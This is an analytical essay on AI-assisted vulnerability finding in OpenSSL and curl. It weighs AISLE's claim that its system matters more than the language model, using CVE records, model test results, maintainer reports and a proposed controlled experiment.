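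A proper estimate would need at least two teams to search the same version at the same time, without communicating or publishing anything until both had finished. OpenSSL has now published dozens of vulnerabilities that were in version 3.6.0, so an easier test would be to run the analyzer on that version, using models trained before the advisories appeared, and count how many of those vulnerabilities it finds. This would measure recall only for known flaws, which are likely to be easier to find, so recall for all flaws would probably be lower.

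### Was Schneier right that AI is changing security faster than expected?

On 18 February 2026, Schneier quoted Fort's account of the January release and concluded that AI vulnerability finding "is changing cybersecurity, faster than expected" and that both attackers and defenders would use it.

The January release alone was weak evidence for such a broad statement. It concerned one company and one library, and the claim that AI had found the flaws came from that company. A share of 12 out of 12 is also less impressive when few others are searching. A single skilled team that happened to focus on OpenSSL that winter could have produced the same result without any general change.

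Later events support Schneier's main claim much better. In early November 2025, OpenSSL's index listed 46 vulnerabilities numbered for the four years from 2022 to 2025. From January to 1 December 2026, OpenSSL published at least 78, of which it rated three High, 14 Moderate and 61 Low. For ten of those in June and August, the credits name Anthropic or OpenAI as the reporter's employer or as a collaborator. So the change did not depend on AISLE. AISLE lost its near-monopoly because others could now do similar work, which is also a sign of the change.

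"Faster than expected" is harder to test, because Schneier did not say who had expected what. The number of published vulnerabilities rose suddenly, but most were minor. Part of the increase may have come from people who began examining OpenSSL because AISLE had shown there were vulnerabilities to find.

The prediction about attackers has less support in OpenSSL's case. The Hacker News' *OpenSSL Fixes High-Severity DTLS Flaw That Can Leak Heap Memory Unencrypted* (2026) reported no attacks even for September's high-severity vulnerability, which can leak memory through DTLS, a version of TLS for connections that may lose or reorder data. But attackers do not publish their discoveries, so their use of AI would show up late or not at all.

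Celos, a reader of Schneier's blog, rejected this measure of success altogether, arguing that AI cannot find every vulnerability, that the ones it misses are what matter, and that an attacker has to get lucky only once. This is an argument about recall, the share of all existing vulnerabilities that a tool finds. Later discoveries in the OpenSSL code AISLE had analyzed support it, since at least 25 vulnerabilities that have since become known were still in branch 3.6 after the January fixes.

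But the remaining flaws are not all equally likely to be found. Three people reported the same QUIC flaw within three weeks, and an attacker with similar tools could have found it too. If attackers and defenders search in similar ways, repairs remove the flaws that attackers would probably have found first. In that case, even a search with low recall can protect users more than one would expect from its recall, if they install the fixes.

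## Whether the system or the language model matters more

AISLE argues that its advantage comes more from the system it has built around its language models than from the choice of model. In April 2026 Fort wrote that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model". A moat, in business, is an advantage that competitors cannot easily copy, so the slogan combines a claim about what produces results with a claim about what rivals can copy. Most of AISLE's evidence concerns the first claim. If every company can rent the same excellent model, that model may account for most of the results without giving any of them an advantage over the others.

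### The argument and what "system" covers

Fort's argument has five steps:

1. Finding and repairing flaws consists of separate tasks: choosing code to examine, spotting a flaw, weeding out false alarms and writing a patch.
2. No model is best at all of these tasks, and ability does not rise steadily with a model's size or price. Fort calls this uneven pattern the "jagged frontier".
3. Cheap models can spot many flaws once they have the right piece of code in front of them.
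4. A cheap model can read far more code for the same money, which makes up for its weaker reasoning.
5. Results therefore depend mainly on how well the system directs the models and filters their answers.

The claim about coverage is the most important, and arithmetic shows when it holds. If a model has a chance *p* of noticing a flaw each time it reads the code, and the readings are independent, its chance of noticing the flaw at least once in *n* readings is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in three, the model will notice the flaw at least once in ten readings 98% of the time. But if the model cannot understand the flaw at all, *p* is zero and more readings will not help. Each extra reading can also produce new false alarms, so coverage is useful only with a good filter.

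Engineers often call the software around a model a harness. Aspen Digital, a policy programme, describes it as the layer that connects a model to tools, memory and a workspace. AISLE's "system" includes this software, which prepares background information for the model, checks its findings in several rounds and drafts patches. Fort also counts as part of the system the security expertise of the people who build and run it, and the trust they earn by working with the same maintainers for a long time.

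This broad definition makes the thesis easier to defend but harder to test. If AISLE's researchers reject a model's mistakes by hand, their work counts as part of the system, so the system's success could be due largely to their skill.

The thesis covers finding and fixing flaws, not building attacks. Fort accepts that Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model, is almost certainly much more powerful in general.

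### CVE-2026-28386: one flaw, two reports

AISLE's main example from OpenSSL is CVE-2026-28386, the Low-severity flaw in AES-CFB encryption. AISLE reported it on 6 January 2026, and Alex Gaynor of Anthropic reported it 63 days later, on 10 March. The CVE record in GCVE shows that OpenSSL reserved a CVE number for the flaw on 27 February, before Gaynor's report, so there is little doubt that AISLE reported it first.

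Being first does not show that AISLE was better at finding the flaw. AISLE had been searching OpenSSL since August 2025, but Anthropic has not said when Gaynor started. If Gaynor began on 1 March, Anthropic needed nine days. The two companies may also have spent very different amounts of time and money on OpenSSL, or examined its parts in different orders.

Luck could also explain the gap. Suppose two equally able teams start on the same day, and each has the same chance of finding the flaw each day it searches. If each team takes two months on average, the average gap between their discoveries is also two months.

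It is also unclear which model Anthropic used. Fort wrote that Gaynor was "likely using Mythos", but OpenSSL lists only Gaynor's name and employer, and Anthropic did not announce Mythos until 7 April. Fort's claim is a guess unless Anthropic confirms it. Gaynor could have used an older model or found the flaw by hand.

Fort warned against drawing sweeping conclusions from one shared discovery, but said it was consistent with the thesis. It is equally consistent with the opposite view, since a team with a worse system and a better model could also have reported the flaw second. In June, Fort put more weight on the April release as a whole, in which OpenSSL credited AISLE with five vulnerabilities and Anthropic with one. He noted, however, that nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of OpenSSL the company had searched.

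### The "jagged frontier" tests

After Anthropic announced Mythos, Fort tested whether much cheaper models could recognise flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. Several were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model received a short piece of code in a single request and could not use tools or run code.

One test used a flaw in FreeBSD's network file system, where the code copied data without checking its length. AISLE later repeated it with the repaired code. Another used a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD's network code, which is harder to see because it depends on how very large numbers wrap around. The third used a harmless Java program that seems to put a user's text into a database command but actually discards it. These are the results for the eight models that took both the FreeBSD and OpenBSD tests:

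| Model | Harmless Java program | FreeBSD flaw | FreeBSD after repair: runs judged safe | OpenBSD flaw: AISLE's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | Wrong | Found | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Kimi K2 | Right | Found | 0 of 3 | A− |
| Gemma 4 31B | Wrong | Found | 0 of 1 | B+ |
| DeepSeek R1 | Right | Found | 0 of 3 | B− |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Wrong | Found | – | C+ |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Right | Found | 0 of 3 | C |
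| Codestral 2508 | Wrong | Found | 1 of 3 | D |
| Qwen3 32B | Right in 3 of 4 runs | Found | 2 of 3 | F |

The models' results varied from task to task. GPT-OSS-120b did best on both operating system flaws but misjudged the simple Java program. Qwen3 32B found the FreeBSD flaw but labeled the faulty OpenBSD code robust.

Fort also gave the Java program to larger models, bringing the total to more than 25, and described the results as close to "inverse scaling", with small models beating large ones. The full list doesn't support that very well, and size seems not to have reliably predicted success in either direction. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were right every time, while small models such as GPT-4.1 Nano were wrong. Fort's summary says that every Anthropic model up to Opus 4.5 failed, but the list marks three of them as partly or borderline right.

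The perfect score on the FreeBSD flaw does not by itself show that the models can distinguish vulnerable code from repaired code, because a model that calls all code vulnerable will find every flaw. Four of the eight models also reported a vulnerability every time they were given the repaired version. These four had identified the missing length check in the original code, so they were not simply guessing.

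The tests also provide little evidence about systems, because they used the same minimal system throughout and changed the model. Grades on the OpenBSD flaw ranged from A+ to F, which suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal. The tests did not include Mythos, so they do not measure its lead over the other models.

### Judging selected code and searching a whole codebase

The obvious objection is that Fort had already done the hard part of finding an unknown flaw, which is picking the right function out of many thousands. The models received that function, sometimes with a hint about what to consider. Fort acknowledged that this made the results an upper limit on what the models could do in an unaided search, but answered that a good system, including Anthropic's, narrows the search before a model judges the code.

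AISLE then built nano-analyzer, the simple scanner that later found real bugs in FreeBSD without being told where to look. Before that search, Fort tested it on the whole file containing the known FreeBSD flaw, 1,653 lines long. Three models (GPT-OSS-20b, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3 32B) took both this test and the earlier one, which allows a rough comparison:

| | One request, one function | nano-analyzer, whole file |
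|---|---|---|
| Found the flaw before the repair | 9 of 9 runs | 6 of 9 runs |
| Did not report it after the repair | 5 of 9 runs | 8 of 9 runs |

With nano-analyzer, the same models made fewer false reports, though they missed the flaw more often in the longer text. This comparison supports AISLE's thesis better than the original tests do, because it changed the system while keeping the models the same. But the numbers are small, and the scores for the repaired file count only false reports of that one flaw.

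An outside test also suggests that the system around the model matters. clearbluejar kept the same model but added a stage to nano-analyzer that checks whether the suspicious code is reachable. False alarms fell from 30 to 5, and the real flaw was still among the findings.

But the model also mattered within nano-analyzer. Fort ran six models on four tests: the FreeBSD flaw, its repaired version, another FreeBSD bug and one of AISLE's OpenSSL findings. GPT-5.4, the most expensive of the six, was the only one to get every run right. It was therefore best or joint best on each test, although Fort concluded that no single model was best on everything. GPT-OSS-120b had only one miss, at less than a fiftieth of the price.

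The OpenSSL finding was CVE-2025-11187, the unchecked length in PKCS#12 files. Fort chose it because the models found it more reliably than any of AISLE's other fourteen findings, yet the two smallest GPT-5.4 models found it in only one run out of three. They reliably found only a handful of the fifteen, and there were some that no model found. Compared with nano-analyzer, AISLE's full analyzer must therefore have had stronger models, a better system, more human help or some combination of these. AISLE has not named the models it used on OpenSSL, so its fifteen findings are not enough to determine which of these made the difference.

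Aspen Digital cites further support from Niels Provos, who used a harness with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to replicate findings from models like Mythos. This suggests that those findings did not require Mythos. It does not show that a weak model would have been enough, because Opus 4.6 was a leading model that Anthropic had announced only two months before Mythos.

### Anthropic's results in OpenSSL in June 2026

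In April, OpenSSL credited AISLE on five vulnerabilities and Anthropic on one. In June, it credited Anthropic or its Claude model on eight of the 18 vulnerabilities and AISLE on two. If the April count is evidence for AISLE's system, the June count should be evidence against it. Over both months, OpenSSL credited Anthropic or Claude on nine vulnerabilities and AISLE on seven.

| June 2026 | Anthropic or Claude | AISLE |
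|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities credited | 8 | 2 |
| With no other reporter | 6 | 1 |
| High | 1 | 0 |
| Moderate | 2 | 1 |
| Low | 5 | 1 |
| Dates of the reports | 16 to 27 April | 26 and 30 March |

The six vulnerabilities that only Anthropic or its collaborator reported were all in branch 3.4 or older ones, so they were present throughout AISLE's search. One of them, CVE-2026-45445, is in the OCB encryption mode, where AISLE had reported and fixed a different flaw months earlier. When a program called OCB through a certain function, OpenSSL ignored the initialization vector the program supplied. Every message under the same key then used the same starting value, which could expose the contents and let an attacker forge messages.

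Gaynor reported seven of the eight on 16 and 17 April, little more than a week after Anthropic announced Mythos. The new model may have helped, but OpenSSL names Claude in only one of the eight credits, for the High vulnerability, and does not say which version. Anthropic's own system, security researchers and ample computing power may also have contributed. AISLE was also turning to other software by then.

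Anthropic also helped with repairs, which Fort had presented as a strength of AISLE's system. Gaynor helped write two of the June fixes, and OpenSSL's developers based two others on Gaynor's recommendations.

Broader figures also provide some evidence that better models matter. The research group Epoch AI counted High and Critical vulnerabilities from 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. These organisations presumably did not all improve their systems in the same two months, so a new model is a natural explanation. But Anthropic launched Mythos together with Project Glasswing, a programme that offered its partners and others up to $100 million in usage credits, so some of the increase may have come from more searching rather than a better model.

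### The curl comparison

AISLE's best evidence comes from curl, the data transfer program, because several companies searched it in 2026 and its maintainers judged the results.

| Date in 2026 | Search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Mythos | Five claimed vulnerabilities, one confirmed |
| 24 August | Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security | Reportedly nothing new |
| 24 to 27 August | AISLE | Six CVEs published on 2 September |
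| October | AISLE, full audit | 24 CVEs, by AISLE's count |
| 5 November | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 45 claimed vulnerabilities |

#### The Mythos scan in May

Someone with access to Mythos ran the first scan for curl, which produced five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), the curl team spent hours on these and accepted one, of Low severity. Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. The scan also found about 20 other bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing".

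That result cannot be fairly compared with AISLE's, because tools from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg pointed out that curl had more bugs, and easier ones to find, when those earlier tools scanned it.

#### Six vulnerabilities in August

By August the order had changed, and AISLE searched after Mythos. In *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, Fort reproduces a 24 August post in which Stenberg said that Mythos could find nothing more and that Codex Security showed an empty list. The next day Stenberg posted the score as 0 for Mythos and 29 for AISLE. The 29 were reports, not confirmed vulnerabilities, but six soon received CVE numbers, all with a severity rating of Low.

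curl's own records confirm the six. curl's *CVE-2026-80229* (2026), *CVE-2026-80230* and *CVE-2026-80231* give 24 August as the date of the report, *CVE-2026-80255* and *CVE-2026-82209* give 26 August, and *CVE-2026-82208* gives 27 August. All six credit Fort. They make up most of the ten vulnerabilities that Stenberg (2026), in *[SECURITY ADVISORIES] curl 8.22.0*, announced on 2 September.

The curl project received three of the six AISLE reports on the same day that Stenberg published the other tools' empty results. Fort wrote that AISLE ran its system only after that post, which made the comparison unusually clean. If so, AISLE had only hours to scan the code, check the findings and send them. A fast system could do that, but AISLE may also have started earlier.

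Stenberg asked AISLE for a full security review of curl, according to the press release *AISLE's AI Security Platform Accounts for 75% of CVEs* (2026). AISLE counts 24 CVEs from that audit, 18 of which came out on 14 October. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) put AISLE's total at 35, more than any other group or person had ever found in curl. AISLE's own figures add up to the same total, with five by April, six in June and 24 from the audit.

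In explaining the success, Stenberg wrote that several AISLE engineers had spent "a lot of time and energy" on curl, and that "a team of skilled humans" stood behind the findings. Fort's broad definition of the system includes those people. But their work also means that the comparison was between months of effort by a specialised team and scans that may have taken far less effort.

#### Anthropic's 45 reports in November

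Anthropic's empty result was followed by new reports of vulnerabilities in curl. In late October a curl maintainer signed the project up for OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic searches important open-source projects. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that on 5 November the service sent curl 23 ordinary bugs and 45 claimed vulnerabilities, of which the scanner itself rated one Medium and 44 Low. Even if only one in five of the claimed vulnerabilities was real, as in May, AISLE's audit had missed nine.

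Stenberg did not think Anthropic had officially said which model the scanner uses. Anthropic may have improved its model, its system or both since August, and some of the code was new. A tool finding nothing on one occasion does not show the limit of what its model can do. This supports AISLE's thesis, but it also makes AISLE's "six to zero" a weaker measure of Mythos.

### Who benefits from each answer

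AISLE sold a system, and customers would have had less reason to buy it if access to the best model were enough. AISLE's new owner, Cohere, develops its own models and benefits if customers believe they don't need the leading American ones. Anthropic sells access to models and benefits if people think Mythos is exceptional. OpenAI sells both models and Codex Security.

Maintainers are more independent, but they receive help from these companies. AISLE's customer story about curl quotes Stenberg calling the product "awesome", and curl also uses Anthropic's scanner. Still, Stenberg has published results that embarrassed Anthropic and others that showed what AISLE might have missed, so his account deserves more trust than either company's.

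### An experiment that would decide the question

AISLE and Anthropic differ in both their systems and their models, so comparing their totals cannot separate the two. A proper experiment would run each system with each model. With invented numbers of confirmed vulnerabilities, the results might look like this:

| | Cheap model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple system | 4 | 10 |
| Expert system | 12 | 30 |

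Here the expert system finds 8 more vulnerabilities than the simple one with the cheap model and 20 more with the strong model, an average of 14. The strong model finds 6 more than the cheap one in the simple system and 18 more in the expert system, an average of 12. The system therefore matters slightly more, but each improvement adds much more when combined with the other. Comparing only the cheap model in the expert system, which finds 12, with the strong model in the simple system, which finds 10, would miss the 30 found by the strong model in the expert system.

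The answer would also depend on which models and systems the testers chose. The choice of model would look more important if the cheap model were weaker, as would the choice of system if the simple system were cruder. The experiment could show which matters more for the products tested, but not for AI security in general.

All four combinations would have to search the same version of the code in the same period, using models trained before anyone published the code's flaws. Each would need several runs. Maintainers would judge the findings without knowing which combination produced them, and the testers would count false alarms as well as real flaws.

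If every combination of system and model has the same amount of money to spend, a cheap model can read the code many more times, which is the advantage AISLE claims for it. Limiting each combination to the same amount of text would remove that advantage. Equal spending is closer to the choice a customer faces, but the budget has to include the researchers' working hours, or a company could improve its score by adding people.

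AISLE could run half of this experiment alone. It says its analyzer works with many models, so it could search one old version of OpenSSL with a cheap model and then with a strong one, and publish both results. The other half would require running the same models in Anthropic's system, which only Anthropic can arrange.
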